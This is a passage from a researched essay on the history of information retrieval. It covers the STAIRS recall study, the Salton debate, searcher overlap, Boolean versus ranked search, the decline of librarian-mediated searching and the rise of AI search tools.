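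Designers knew before the web that hidden changes to a query could confuse searchers. Anick, Brennan and colleagues (1990), in *A Direct Manipulation Interface for Boolean Information Retrieval via Natural Language Query*, interviewed customer support staff at the computer company Digital. The staff preferred to type questions in plain language, but the results sometimes puzzled them because the software removed word endings, dropped words and added synonyms. They often asked for ways to override it. The team's prototype displayed each word or phrase of the query as a tile. Words that the system had dropped stayed on the screen as inactive tiles, and each active tile showed how many articles contained the term. The user could click to restore or remove a word, and the system would run the search again.

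PubMed's Search Details, Mead's WHY command and Google's spelling-correction notice all let users who look see changes that would otherwise be hidden. Current AI tools often show less. Zhou and Bishtawi found that the four they tested frequently ignored or misinterpreted Boolean operators and quotation marks. When a document was missing from the results, users often couldn't tell whether the tool lacked it, had misinterpreted the question or had failed to retrieve it. The system can also change between searches. PPC Land points out that Google can replace the model behind AI Mode with only an employee's social media post as notice.

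Suppose the nursing manager asks an AI search tool today whether long shifts lead to medication errors, and the model treats "long shifts" as "night shifts", which have a large literature of their own. The answer is fluent and cites a dozen sound studies of night work, but none covers 12-hour day shifts. In the mid-1980s search, a suspiciously low hit count revealed the same gap in vocabulary. The AI answer gives the manager no hit count to question, and its references appear to be on the right subject.

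## Did Boolean experts find more than ranked search?

When researchers compared Boolean searching with ranked search, neither performed consistently better. Skilled Boolean searchers usually retrieved useful documents but missed a large share of the relevant ones, often without realising it. Few researchers have measured those misses, because they would first have to find the relevant documents that the searcher didn't.

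### The STAIRS study

The best-known test grew out of a lawsuit over BART, the San Francisco Bay Area's rapid transit system. Blair (1996) recounts in *STAIRS Redux* that the city was suing the engineering contractors over delays and cost overruns, in a case worth $237 million. One defendant had loaded its documents into STAIRS, IBM's full-text search system. The parties had settled by the time of the test, but the company faced other large lawsuits and paid to find out how well STAIRS worked.

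*An Evaluation of Retrieval Effectiveness for a Full-Text Document-Retrieval System* (Blair and Maron, 1985) reports the results of searches on a collection of just under 40,000 documents, or about 350,000 pages, including personal letters and minutes of meetings. Searchers could use Boolean operators, require words to be adjacent or in the same sentence, and build their own thesaurus. The documents had no subject headings from human indexers.

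The two lawyers who had led the defence made 51 requests for information. Two paralegals, who knew the case and had experience with STAIRS, turned the requests into queries and could question the lawyers as often as they liked. The lawyers read paper copies of the results, marked each document as vital, satisfactory, marginally relevant or irrelevant, and asked for more searching if they weren't satisfied. The lawyers had said they needed at least 75% of the relevant documents to defend the case. A search ended only when the lawyer stated in writing that it had met that standard.

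Blair and Maron calculated results for 40 of the requests and used the other 11 to check their methods. Precision averaged 79%, so about four in five of the documents the lawyers read were useful. Recall, the share of relevant documents that a search found, averaged 20% and ranged from 2.8% to 78.7%. Only the search with the highest recall met the lawyers' standard.

The paralegals were not trained librarians, so the study doesn't directly measure how well professional intermediaries searched. But using a go-between doesn't seem to have caused the low recall. For five of the requests, the researchers had the lawyer search at the terminal instead. The lawyers averaged 15% recall and the paralegals 11%, but with so few requests the difference was not statistically significant.

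The main problem was vocabulary. For one request about an accident, the paralegals searched for "accident" along with several names. People who were critical of what had happened used that word, but those who might be to blame preferred "unfortunate situation" or "difficulty". The minutes of one meeting opened with a remark that everyone knew why they were there. Other documents discussed only the technical fault or were written before the accident.

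Another request used the phrase "trap correction", but the researchers found documents that called the same thing "wire warp" or the "shunt correction system". Its inventor called it the "Roman circle method", and people who had tested it in another city called it the "air truck". The researchers spent more than 40 hours online tracing these names and stopped only because they ran out of time. For a third request, the paralegals had used three key terms, and the researchers later found 26 more that led to relevant documents.

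Joining terms with AND made searches miss even more relevant documents. Blair and Maron illustrate this with invented probabilities. Suppose there is a 60% chance that the searcher thinks of a certain word and a 70% chance that a relevant document contains it. The chance of both is 0.6 × 0.7, or 42%. For a second word, the chances are 50% and 60%, which gives 30%. The chance that a query requiring both words finds a relevant document is then 0.42 × 0.30, or about 13%. If the query requires five words and every chance is 70%, it finds the document with a chance of 0.7¹⁰, or less than 3%.

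These figures somewhat overstate the problem. They are calculated as if the words were independent, but a document that contains one of the right words is more likely to contain another. They also describe a single query, whereas the paralegals pooled the results of many. Still, the problem is real. Queries with four or five required terms were common in the test, and searchers needed them because some single words matched more than 10,000 documents.

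The results astonished the lawyers. They knew the case better than anyone, but they had seen only the documents the searches retrieved, and most of those were good. Blair connects their mistake with what the information scientist Don Swanson called the "fallacy of abundance" in 1960. In a large collection, almost any sensible query finds something useful, and a reader with plenty of useful material has little reason to suspect there is more.

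### Estimating what nobody had found

The collection's 40,000 documents were too many to read for every request, and a random sample of the whole collection would reveal little. A typical request had 100 to 200 relevant documents, or 0.25% to 0.5% of the collection, so a sample of 400 would contain one or two of them on average. Blair and Maron drew such a sample as a check and found no missed documents in it.

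They therefore sampled near misses. Suppose that a searcher had used the query `nurses AND night AND medication AND error`. A relevant document that says "wrong doses" might contain the first three words but not "error". It would then match this query:

`nurses AND night AND medication NOT error`

A query with four terms has 14 such variants, in which one, two or three of the terms are excluded. No document can match two variants, or both a variant and the original query, so the researchers never had to sort out duplicates. They also added synonyms to the terms and repeated the process. They then gave the lawyers random samples from the resulting sets, without telling them which documents came from their own searches.

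Suppose a search has found 30 relevant documents and one set of near misses contains 600 documents. The researchers draw 100 of these at random, and the lawyer marks 20 as relevant, so they estimate that the full set has 120 relevant documents. Recall is then 30 out of 150, or 20%.

The method tends to overestimate recall because it doesn't count relevant documents outside the sampled sets, so the true average was probably below 20%. The estimate also depends on the lawyers' judgments being stable. Blair reports that the researchers sent them some of the same documents again over the six months of the test. The lawyers sometimes moved a document down a grade, but never from relevant to irrelevant or the other way round.

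Blair argues more broadly that recall figures depend on how hard the evaluator looks for missed documents. An evaluator who makes a few half-hearted attempts will find few and report high recall. IBM told the researchers that its own studies had put recall for STAIRS at 80% to 90%. The independent test took two researchers and six support staff half a year and cost almost half a million dollars, which helps explain why so few people have run similar tests.

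### Salton's objection

Salton (1986), in *Another Look at Automatic Text-Retrieval Systems*, accepted Blair and Maron's measurements but not their conclusions that full-text searching works badly in large collections and that human indexing would be worth its cost. He pointed out that they had tested neither a human-indexed system nor a small collection for comparison. He thought that finding 20% of the relevant documents while retrieving so little irrelevant material was normal, and even good.

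Salton's main evidence was F. W. Lancaster's evaluation of MEDLARS, published in 1968. MEDLARS is a better test of professional searching than STAIRS, because its indexers used MeSH headings and trained analysts wrote the queries. Across about 300 searches of a file of more than 700,000 documents, recall averaged 58% and precision 50%. Lancaster also worked out how recall and precision would change if the analysts made their queries narrower or broader, and Salton compared the STAIRS result with those figures.

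| Searches | Recall | Precision | Documents retrieved |
|---|---|---|---|
| MEDLARS, narrow | 19% | 80% | 40–50 |
| MEDLARS, average | 58% | 50% | 175 |
| MEDLARS, broad | 89% | 20% | 500–600 |
| STAIRS, average | 20% | 79% | Varied by request |

The STAIRS searches look almost the same as narrow MEDLARS searches. By this argument, the paralegals had chosen to search narrowly, as would suit many researchers and students, and could have found more by broadening their queries. Blair and Maron had already argued that broader queries would give the lawyers too many irrelevant documents. Salton answered that even the broad MEDLARS searches retrieved less than 0.1% of the file.

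That answer is weaker than it looks. Salton himself thought irrelevant documents were easy to exclude from MEDLARS searches because the database covered all of biomedicine. The STAIRS documents all concerned one lawsuit, so the kind of word that singles out a subject in MEDLARS might occur in a quarter of them. The lawyers also believed they already had three quarters of the relevant documents, so they had no reason to ask for a broader search.

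Salton had better evidence on human indexing. A NASA test in the 1970s ran 40 requests against 44,000 records, about as many as in STAIRS. Searching the words in titles and abstracts gave 78% recall and 63% precision, while searching the headings assigned by human experts gave 56% recall and 74% precision. However, abstracts of technical reports are written to state their subject plainly, unlike letters from people who may be to blame for an accident.

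Blair and Maron published a point-by-point reply in 1990. In 1996, Blair mainly defended the way they had measured recall, and criticised a more favourable study that readers often contrasted with theirs. In that 1985 study, Carol Tenopir searched fewer than 1,000 articles from the *Harvard Business Review*. Full-text searches found an average of 3.5 relevant articles per question, and subject-heading searches found 1.2. But Tenopir did not revise the queries after seeing the results, and counted only the relevant articles that at least one of four types of query had found. Blair argued that if there were really 50 or 60 relevant articles per question, the difference of 2.3 between the two methods would not be statistically significant.

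Blair also reported that a study of court decisions by Dabney had found similarly poor results for full-text searching, as had unpublished tests at Westlaw. These results support the finding that full-text searches miss a great deal, but they don't settle whether searches of human-assigned headings miss less, which was Salton's point.

The MEDLARS evaluation also shows that trained analysts with a good controlled vocabulary still missed relevant documents, partly because of their own choices. Lancaster traced the causes of 797 failures to retrieve a relevant document. In Salton's summary, poor indexing contributed to 37% of them, the analyst's query to 35%, inadequate communication with the user to 25%, and a gap in the vocabulary to 10%. The figures add up to more than 100% because some failures had several causes.

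### Different searchers, different documents

*A Study of Information Seeking and Retrieving. II. Users, Questions, and Effectiveness* (Saracevic and Kantor, 1988) tested whether experts searching Dialog for the same question would find roughly the same documents, as they should if expert searching were precise. Forty people, mostly academics and graduate students, each supplied a written question from their current work. The researchers paid 36 experienced searchers to search five or six questions each, so that every question had five independent searches. Three project staff members ran another four searches per question, for a total of 360. The researchers merged the results for each question, removed duplicates and sent up to about 150 of the most recent records to the person who had asked it, who marked each one as relevant, partially relevant or not relevant.

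*A Study of Information Seeking and Retrieving. III. Searchers, Searches, and Overlap* (Saracevic and Kantor, 1988) compared every pair of the paid searchers who had worked on the same question and found little agreement. On average, only 27% of one searcher's terms and 17% of the records retrieved also appeared in the other's search. In 59% of the comparisons, the overlap in records was 5% or less. The overlap in terms explained only 2.5% of the variation in the overlap in records, perhaps because one additional AND can change a set completely.

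Salton quotes a higher figure from Cyril Cleverdon, who ran the NASA test. Cleverdon put the overlap between two intermediaries' search results at about 40%. Even with that much overlap, a client who went to a different intermediary would get a mostly different list.

The average paid searcher in the Dialog experiment had 54% precision and 20% recall. The recall figure matches the one for STAIRS but has a different meaning. Saracevic and Kantor measured recall as a searcher's share of the relevant records that the nine searches for a question had found between them. They did not look for documents that all nine had missed, so true recall can only have been lower.

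Of the 2,791 records that users marked as relevant or partially relevant, 61% turned up in just one of the nine searches, so a second searcher would often have added a good deal. Agreement between searches was also a useful sign of relevance. Users rated 46% of the records from only one search as at least partially relevant, compared with 85% of those that five searches found. Saracevic and Kantor suggested having several people search the same question independently and starting with the records they had in common.

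How often the searchers used Dialog had no significant effect on their precision or recall, although about a third used it every day and nearly a quarter used it less than twice a month. All of them were experienced, so the finding can't be extended to beginners. Carol Fenichel's 1981 study included novices and also found that experience predicted results poorly. Gauch and Smith (1993) describe observations that even experienced searchers misused vocabulary and rarely reformulated their queries.

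Saracevic and Kantor also gave the searchers psychological tests, including one for word association. Records found by people with above-average scores on that test had 60% higher odds of being relevant. That fits the STAIRS evidence that the hard part of searching is thinking of what other people might have written. But the calculation treats thousands of records as independent, although 36 people found them. When the researchers compared whole searches, word association had no significant effect on precision or recall.

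The paid searchers could all use Dialog's commands and choose terms from a thesaurus, so these results don't mean that anybody could have done the work. Among people with those basics, more frequent use did not reliably produce better searches, and a good search was only one of several that a competent person might have run.

### Boolean against ranked search

The case for ranked search was strongest in law. *Natural Language vs. Boolean Query Evaluation* (Turtle, 1994) compared Boolean and natural-language search on Westlaw with expert searchers and found that natural-language search gave better results. Because the searchers were experts, poor Boolean technique is unlikely to explain the result.

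Tests of the rival products favoured Boolean searching. Tenopir and Cahn compared TARGET and FREESTYLE with Boolean searches of full-text newspapers on the same services. On Dialog, 56% of the records that TARGET retrieved were relevant, against 61% for Boolean. On Nexis, the figures were 53% for FREESTYLE and 64% for Boolean. In a comparison published in 1998, Paris and Tibbo also found that Boolean searching outperformed FREESTYLE more often than the reverse.

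Differences between the products may explain part of the conflict. Westlaw's WIN had a thesaurus of legal terms, whereas TARGET had no thesaurus and FREESTYLE had only a general one. The newspaper test also measured only precision, so a ranked system that filled its list with weak matches would score badly even if the best articles were at the top and the user never read the rest.

Hersh and Hickam (1995), in *An Evaluation of Interactive Boolean and Natural Language Searching*, controlled for more of these differences. They built three search systems with similar screens for the same electronic medical textbook, which they divided into 6,623 short documents. One was Boolean and listed its results in no particular order. Another ranked documents with a form of TF-IDF. The third also ranked them but matched medical concepts instead of words, so "hypertension" matched "high blood pressure".

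The searchers were 21 final-year medical students. The researchers assigned each of them at random to two of the systems, gave them half an hour of instruction, and had them search nine questions on each. The 106 questions came from doctors in a hospital clinic. One, for example, asked whether beta-blockers were suitable for a pregnant woman with an overactive thyroid. The students had to find a few relevant documents, or give up after four or five attempts. Physicians then judged the results. These are the averages for documents that they considered definitely relevant:

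| System | Recall | Precision | Documents retrieved, mean | Documents retrieved, median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boolean | 71% | 19% | 42 | 15.5 |
| Ranked by words | 75% | 15% | 22 | 20 |
| Ranked by concepts | 67% | 16% | 23 | 18.5 |

None of the differences in recall or precision was statistically significant. The students spent a little over six minutes per question with each system and had no overall favourite. Their recall was much higher than in the STAIRS study, partly because the researchers counted only the relevant documents that at least one of the three systems had found. Each question also had few relevant documents, and recall tended to fall as that number rose.

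The Boolean results varied more. A few queries retrieved so many documents that they pushed the mean far above the median. The researchers also had two different students search some of the questions on the same system. The two students' precision was fairly similar on the ranked systems, but on the Boolean system one student's precision did not predict the other's. Only 14 questions could be used for this comparison, but the result fits the low agreement between the Dialog searchers. A ranked system may give different people similar results because many of them simply type in the question and because everyone gets a list of similar length.

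Hersh and Hickam also summarise earlier comparisons. Robertson and Thompson (1990) tested search intermediaries on a system called CIRT and found that Boolean and ranked searching performed about equally well. In a 1994 study of MEDLINE by Hersh and colleagues, novices who used a natural-language system did about as well as more experienced searchers who used the traditional one, which suggests that ranking could make up for a lack of training. Counting their own experiment, Hersh and Hickam concluded that all but Turtle's of the four interactive comparisons found similar performance. Hersh's later experiments for TREC, a long-running series of retrieval tests, again found no clear difference.

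A recent comparison points the same way. In *The Relevance of Natural Language Versus Terms and Connectors Searching*, Taylor (2025) tested both methods on the current versions of Westlaw and Lexis and found no statistically significant difference for either of two hypothetical legal problems. Taylor suggests that law schools might spend less time teaching Boolean searching. But a test with only two problems can easily miss a real difference, and it can't show whether Boolean searching is better for an unusual kind of question.

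### A few good documents, or all of them

The results conflict less when the searcher's task is considered. The medical students needed only a few relevant documents per question, as a busy doctor would, and either method was adequate for that.

The STAIRS lawyers needed most of the relevant documents. A ranked list alone doesn't meet that need, because someone still has to decide how far down to read. A system that stops at 50 records, as TARGET did, can find at most half of 100 relevant documents or a quarter of 200. A Boolean search has no such limit, but a searcher who adds terms until the results are few enough to read may lose just as many.

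Results also depend on whether people can revise their queries. Hersh and Hickam entered the doctors' original questions, including the patient descriptions, directly into their two ranked systems. The one that matched words had significantly better precision than the one that matched concepts. When the students used the same systems, the difference was no longer significant. People can correct a typing error, try another word or give up on a bad idea, so a test that runs each query once leaves out much of what an expert searcher does and may exaggerate the difference between two systems.

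The interview is even harder to include in such a test. Saracevic and Kantor came close by having their three staff searchers work from different information about the same 40 questions. Recall averaged 18% when the searchers used only the words of the written question, and 32% when they instead listened to a recording of the user explaining the problem and what the information was for. Precision did not change significantly. Adding thesaurus terms to the written question raised recall less, to 25%.

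The finding suggests that understanding the user's purpose helped more than a better list of synonyms. But recall was only 23% when the searchers had both the recording and the written question. If the additional background was what helped, adding the written question shouldn't have cancelled most of the benefit. The same three people also searched each question four times, so they may have learned from one search to the next. With a recording, they couldn't ask follow-up questions, so the experiment didn't measure what a full interview would have added.

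## What happened to searchers and their skills?

Mediated searching, in which an intermediary searches on someone else's behalf, was still growing when cheap alternatives appeared. By 1981, searchers were running about two million MEDLINE searches a year. In the 1984 financial year, trained staff at 2,461 US institutions ran 2.8 million searches on NLM's databases, 11% more than the year before. By the end of the 1990s, at least one medical library had lost nine tenths of its mediated searching, and people with no training did most of the world's searching.

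### Searching without a librarian

In 1982 BRS and Dialog announced discount services, BRS After Dark and Knowledge Index, for people who wanted to search from home or the office. Both offered a selection of databases in the evening at well below daytime rates. College & Research Libraries News reported that the University of Arizona library made BRS After Dark free to its staff and students from the autumn of 1985. The library had rejected Knowledge Index partly because it lacked key databases in some fields. Users at Arizona therefore wrote their own queries, but on a service that librarians had chosen. Some intermediaries also ran their clients' searches on the discount services because of the lower prices.

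NLM had once required three weeks of training. In 1984 it introduced a six-hour class for health professionals, along with courses for the librarians who would teach it. By 1985 librarians at many medical schools were teaching the command language to staff and students, which raised the librarians' status, according to Dorsch and colleagues. Librarians thus began moving from searching to teaching while demand for their searches was still high.

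Grateful Med, NLM's program for doctors, cost about $25 and sold more than 6,500 copies in its first 20 months. The number of individuals with their own codes for NLM's system rose from 630 in 1985 to at least 9,000 in 1987. The program also automated part of pearl growing. Users picked the references they found relevant, and NLM's computer sent back subject headings that might improve the search.

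Between 1990 and 1992, NLM funded 58 projects to take Grateful Med to places without a medical library. Librarians drove to rural hospitals with 20-pound portable computers and hundreds of feet of telephone cord. Many of these hospitals had only one suitable computer, or none, and clinicians said they had no time. Medical records staff and education coordinators often ended up searching for everybody else, so the hospitals were again relying on intermediaries, but with far less training than the earlier ones.

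Libraries could also buy databases on CD-ROM. A disc had no connection charge, so users could make mistakes without adding to the bill. Tilson and East (1994) followed 20 bioscientists at two British universities for a year and found that they were already searching from their desktops instead of relying on a librarian. Most of the scientists used Grateful Med only for simple keyword searches. They also tried other systems to catch what they had missed, which is a reasonable substitute for a better query.

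Smith recounts in *Free MEDLINE Access Worldwide* that the National Library of Medicine made MEDLINE free to anyone with a web browser in 1997. For MEDLINE's 45th anniversary in 2016, the library counted 2.8 billion PubMed searches in a year, a thousand times the 1984 figure, although the count includes queries from third-party software.

Companies knew little about the people they were now selling to. Farber and Shoham (2002) argue in *Users, end-users, and end-user searchers of online information* that for most of three decades the industry was vague about who end users were and judged their needs by asking library staff. Borgman, an information scientist at UCLA, similarly complained in the 1990s that designers had built online library catalogues for skilled intermediaries, and that the catalogues required knowledge ordinary users didn't have.

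### Why people stopped asking

The best figures for a single library come from Memorial University of Newfoundland. *Mediated Computer Search Services Relative to Instruction Services* reports that its health sciences librarians ran 1,754 searches for other people in 1987/88. The library introduced MEDLINE on CD-ROM in 1988 and let university members search remotely in 1991. In 1998/99 the librarians received 164 requests, a fall of 91%.

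In May 1999 the library sent about 1,500 questionnaires to find out why. Only 13% came back, so the percentages are rough. Among people who didn't use the service, 49% preferred to do their own searches, 30% had never heard of it, and 25% mentioned the cost, which was $15 for a topic in one database. Of the 39 people who had used it in the past year, 85% also searched for themselves. They mostly went to a librarian for expertise or to save time.

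59% of all respondents called the service useful, although only 31% had ever used it. The question asked what was useful "for you personally", but some respondents may have been thinking of other people.

Earlier studies summarised in the Newfoundland survey suggest that price and waiting mattered as much as quality. In one, from 1993, most people who used both methods preferred a librarian's search but did most of their searches themselves because of the fees and the delay. When another library abolished its fees, requests rose by 38%. End users had a free option that was available immediately and usually good enough for them, so the decline doesn't show that they had become as good as intermediaries. In a 1992 study, users were satisfied with their own searches 88% of the time. The lawyers in the STAIRS test were also satisfied, although the searches had found only a fifth of the relevant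 documents.

The librarian and editor Barbara Quint thought that intermediaries had helped create the demand that led to their replacement, because people who saw rivals getting quick, authoritative information wanted it too. In *The Elusive Un-Client* (2005), she called mediated searching "just a History Channel project" and urged searchers to look for new clients among middle managers who rarely searched at all.

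Expert searching survived in hospitals. In Winnipeg, Canada, librarians ran about 19,000 searches for health staff, averaging 85 minutes each, or about 27,000 hours in total. *Evolution-revolution-devolution*, a history of the service, dates these searches to 2004–2010, while *Analysis of a librarian-mediated literature search service*, which appears to describe the same ones, reports 19,248 over ten years. Many of the staff could have searched for themselves but preferred to save the time. At a large teaching hospital in London, Ontario, librarians still ran more than 600 searches a year in 2014 and 2015, according to *Evaluation of hospital staff's perceived quality of librarian-mediated literature searching services*. Searching was the library's most popular professional service, but the hospital had nearly 15,000 doctors and staff, so this was about one search a year for every 25 people.

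The remaining searchers also had no agreed standards. *Developing a code of practice for literature searching in health sciences* notes that after more than 40 years of mediated searching, there was no practice standard for running searches, training searchers or judging their work. Four Canadian librarians began drafting one in 2014. By then, many of the searchers who might have used it had moved on to other duties.

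The trade press also shrank. Jeff Pemberton founded *ONLINE* in January 1977 to explain the new services to librarians. It printed a chart of how each system searched particular fields and listed the local user groups where searchers swapped advice. Quint, who had become known through the newsletter of the Southern California group, launched *Searcher* in 1993. The two magazines merged in 2013 as *Online Searcher*, which became part of *Computers in Libraries* in 2023. Ojala (2023) writes in *Welcome Online Searcher* that academic librarians had meanwhile gone from intermediaries to teachers and trainers. The mergers are weaker evidence than the Newfoundland figures because many trade magazines closed or merged in those years for other reasons.

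### What people typed into web search engines

Web search engines recorded every query, so researchers could study millions of end users without asking librarians about them. Jansen and Pooch (2000) brought together the early results in *A Review of Web Searching Studies and a Framework for Future Research*. In about 16 million queries to the German engine Fireball from July 1998, the average query had 1.66 terms, and more than half had just one. Over 97% contained no Boolean operators, although 8% used a phrase. About 59% of users looked at no more than one page of ten results.

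Jansen, Amanda Spink and Tefko Saracevic studied 51,473 queries that 18,113 people sent to the American search engine Excite during part of one day in 1997. Those queries averaged 2.2 terms. A study of almost a billion queries sent to AltaVista over six weeks also found that people typed short queries, mostly looked only at the first ten results, and seldom changed a query.

Excite's logs identified computers rather than people, so everyone who used the same public library terminal counted as one searcher. The AltaVista researchers ended a session after five idle minutes, which would hide some revisions. No log records what the person wanted or whether the results helped, so a one-word query may be a poor attempt at a hard question or a good way to find an airline's website.

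Search habits also varied with the audience. More than a quarter of queries to the New Zealand Digital Library, a collection of computer science documents, contained Boolean operators. Its users presumably knew Boolean logic from programming.

End users also rarely used help that required no logic. Excite's relevance feedback option let a user ask for more pages like a good result, but it accounted for at most 3% of the queries in the log. Jansen and colleagues classified 63% of the sessions that used it as successful and another 17% as partly successful. The option seemed to work for the people who used it, though they may have been those who already had a good result to build on.

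In 2003, Caroline Eastman and Jansen tested whether it mattered that so few people used operators. They took 100 real queries with operators, made a copy of each without them, and ran both versions on three major engines. Most operators made no significant difference to the number of results, the share of relevant ones near the top or their order, although the effect varied between engines. This is plausible because a ranking engine tends to put pages with all the words first whether or not the user types AND. But the researchers judged only about ten results per search, so we can't tell from this test whether operators help someone who needs every relevant page.

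Expert web searchers did search differently. In 2007, Ryen White and Dan Morris of Microsoft Research compared search logs and found that people who used operators also clicked and browsed differently from others, and tended to be more successful. This doesn't contradict Eastman and Jansen, because someone who knows what `site:` does probably also knows which sites are worth searching, and would do well without the operator.

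Even experts now need search operators less. Since 2010, Dan Russell has posted regular research puzzles on a blog about search skills, and many of them depended on techniques such as restricting a search to one site. In *The shifting of SearchResearch* (2025), he reports using `site:` less and less because AI does much of the work specific to searching. He plans to replace most of the puzzles with stories about making sense of what a search finds, a skill that is harder to turn into a puzzle.

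There is less evidence about how people phrase requests to AI search. Google said in May 2025 that queries in AI Mode were two to three times as long as traditional ones. Longer queries can include more detail, but their length doesn't show whether people explain what the information is for, as the nursing manager did in the interview. *What a year of testing & thinking about AI academic search taught me*, Tay's account of testing academic tools, describes a "Blank Box Problem". Librarians complained for two decades that users wouldn't learn operators and field codes. Now users get an empty box and can't tell whether to enter keywords, a sentence or an elaborate prompt, or what the system can do with any of them. This is one specialist's observation, not a measurement, but it suggests that users of natural-language search have to do some guessing about how to phrase a request.

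### Four meanings of "lost skill"

People who say that search skills have been lost may mean that individuals forgot them, that newcomers never learned them, that fewer people work as professional searchers, or that the skills stopped being useful. The evidence is much stronger for some of these claims than for others.

Forgetting has the least support. Showing it would require testing the same searchers before and after years without practice, which none of the studies above did. Russell describes a change of habit, and he can presumably still use `site:`. Saracevic and Kantor's finding that daily and occasional users of Dialog performed about equally well hints that experienced people may keep the skill with little practice. But they compared different people at one time, and all of them were still searching.

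The evidence that newcomers never learned these skills is much stronger. Most Fireball users typed no operators, and most of the British bioscientists never used anything but keywords. Teaching has made little difference. Students struggle with Boolean logic and may not use it even after a class. Some college librarians have proposed dropping it from first-year courses to make time for framing questions and evaluating sources.

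Most of these newcomers lost no skill of their own, since their predecessors had never been able to search either. A doctor in 1975 relied on a librarian's skill, while a doctor with a CD-ROM searched without that help. The change gave millions of people a modest ability to search but made them less likely to consult someone more skilled.

The occupation's decline is also well documented, at least as a fall in the number of searches. The number of jobs lost is harder to establish, because most intermediaries were librarians with other duties and many of them moved into teaching. The decline was also uneven. Librarians kept running searches for clients who were busy and didn't have to pay for the service themselves, as in hospitals.

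Some skills stopped being useful, most clearly handling search commands. Few people still need to truncate words by hand, and Eastman and Jansen's result suggests that by 2003 AND was also mostly unnecessary on the web. But patent searchers and the librarians who work on systematic reviews still write Boolean queries.

These outcomes also need different responses. Refresher training might help people who have forgotten a skill, but it doesn't help a library that no longer employs a searcher. A skill that is no longer useful may not need to be restored.

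### What became of the six skills

Machines have taken over syntax and vocabulary more completely than any other search skills. Most people searching the web or PubMed can now leave both to the system.

Choosing sources is only partly automated. A web engine picks among pages, but the user still decides whether to search the web or look elsewhere. Language models can now help with that decision. In Tay's example, someone who types "cost of living" into a library's list of databases may find nothing because the descriptions say "CPI", for consumer price index. A capable model can supply the right terms. In one of Tay's tests, the model searched for a particular dataset, ExecuComp, by name. It had already identified the dataset as the likely answer and only had to check that the library had it. A searcher in 1973 who remembered every database could do something similar. The model's approach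 presumably works less well for new or obscure sources, which it may be unable to name.

Readers largely have to judge for themselves whether a source deserves trust, and to clarify what they need. Quint observed in 2005 that no search engine attempted a reference interview beyond correcting the spelling. AI Mode occasionally asks clarifying questions, but users still have to notice for themselves that they have asked for the wrong thing, which is hard for those who don't know the literature.

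End users also have to revise their own searches when the first results look wrong. They can do this more cheaply than any Dialog searcher could, but judging by the AltaVista log, they seldom did. Systems that send out many queries at once now do some of the revising before the user sees any results. The user still has to notice when a result answers a slightly different question from the one they asked.

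Almost nobody judges what a search has missed. People usually stop because they have found something, which is sensible for most questions. Nearly four fifths of Fireball users looked at 30 results or fewer. An intermediary who stopped at 30 had seen the total number of hits, and so knew how many were left unread. Tay points out that this clue is disappearing, because an AI search that returns only the closest matches, or only the documents it classifies as relevant, has no stable total.

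### What should librarians have taught?

Goldin (2026), in *Google Has a Secret Reference Desk. Here's How to Use It*, argues that the search bar replaced the reference desk "without replacing the skills behind it". Goldin means the ability to ask a precise question, understand how information is organised and who pays for it, and tell a primary source from a summary. Librarians, editors and fact-checkers used to do much of this for the public. Now people have a search box and, increasingly, a summary above the results that lets them avoid opening a source.

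The account of the six skills largely supports Goldin's view, because end users have to clarify their needs and judge sources alone. Goldin also suspects that Google benefits from users who can't manage without its guidance, but this is harder to show. Google did withdraw some operators, but by its own count hardly anyone was using the plus sign correctly.

Goldin's remedy fits the diagnosis less well. The essay lists 40 features of Google, many of them operators and settings. Some help with sources, such as restricting a search to PDF files, which can bring up the original report rather than a blog post about it. But a person can learn all the syntax and still not know who funded a study. Goldin's plainer advice may be more useful, such as the reminder that a public library card often gives access to databases that Google doesn't cover.

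Tay thinks that librarians, who learned to write queries, have paid too little attention to how well systems rank the results. In a post listed on *Aaron Tay's Musings about librarianship*, Tay complains that the new checklists for evaluating AI search often treat relevance as one category among several, scored on an "I-know-it-when-I-see-it" basis. According to the AI-written summary of the essay in beSpacific's *We're Good at Search Just Not the Kind That the AI era* (2025), Tay argues that training in Boolean logic and controlled vocabularies prepares librarians poorly for systems that use embeddings.

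Intermediaries had good reason not to learn to evaluate rankings, because Dialog and MEDLINE offered none. They learned to control the set of results instead. Lancaster and Saracevic both ran large evaluations, but these were research projects, and working searchers rarely measured their own recall. As late as 2014, the Canadian group found no standard for judging a search. The gap Tay complains about in the checklists is therefore old, but it became more important once ranking determined what people read.

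Tay also says librarians judge AI tools by the wrong tasks. They tend to think of first-year students, who need to learn how to research, or of systematic reviews, which must include every relevant study. Ordinary literature reviews fall between the two, and Tay considers them the best current use of these tools. In another post, Tay rejects the argument that poor rankings help students by making them struggle through irrelevant results. A teacher may choose material from the edges of a subject to help students learn, but irrelevant results from a bad search engine aren't selected for that purpose.

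Library teaching has been slow to respond to either argument. In *Academic Search Literacy in the Age of Generative AI* (2026), Chao Cai and Jane Yatcilla of Purdue University write that it still focuses on traditional tools and gives generative AI only a minor place, although students have adopted AI quickly. They also question whether standards from medicine, where the vocabulary is stable, should apply unchanged to subjects with fuzzier concepts, which never suited Boolean search. A reader of Tay's blog who works in healthcare wrote that most undergraduates become practitioners, who turn to colleagues and guidelines before databases and often lose access to most databases when they graduate. The reader asked whether it made sense to teach them Boolean searching for assignments if they would forget it afterwards.

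## Why do some professions still write Boolean queries?

People who review medical evidence, search patents or recruit staff kept writing Boolean queries after almost everyone else had stopped. Neither Boolean nor ranked search consistently found more, so better results don't explain why. In medicine and patents, other people may need to check a search, which a written query lets them do. Recruiters don't have to make their searches checkable, but they seem to want control over who appears in their results. Lawyers who search for evidence also had a lot to lose from a missed document, yet the courts let them use ranking software for much of the work.

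### What professional searchers do

In *Information Retrieval in the Workplace*, Russell-Rose, Chamberlain and Azzopardi compared their mid-2010s surveys of legal researchers, recruiters and health information specialists with an earlier survey of patent analysts. All four groups rated Boolean logic as the most important feature for writing an effective query. The figures below are medians, except for the number of respondents.

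| | Legal researchers | Recruiters | Health specialists | Patent analysts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Respondents | 108 | 64 | 107 | 81 |
| Hours per search task | 0.3 | 3 | 4 | 12 |
| Queries per task | 3 | 5 | 15 | 15 |
| Results examined | 21 | 30 | 175 | 100 |
| Minutes per result | 5 | 5 | 3 | 5 |

The numbers of queries aren't quite comparable across professions. Health specialists and patent analysts build a strategy line by line and count each line as a query, while recruiters and lawyers keep revising one long string. Most respondents came from mailing lists, online forums and a commercial survey panel. They also described their own habits, and their descriptions may differ from what they do.

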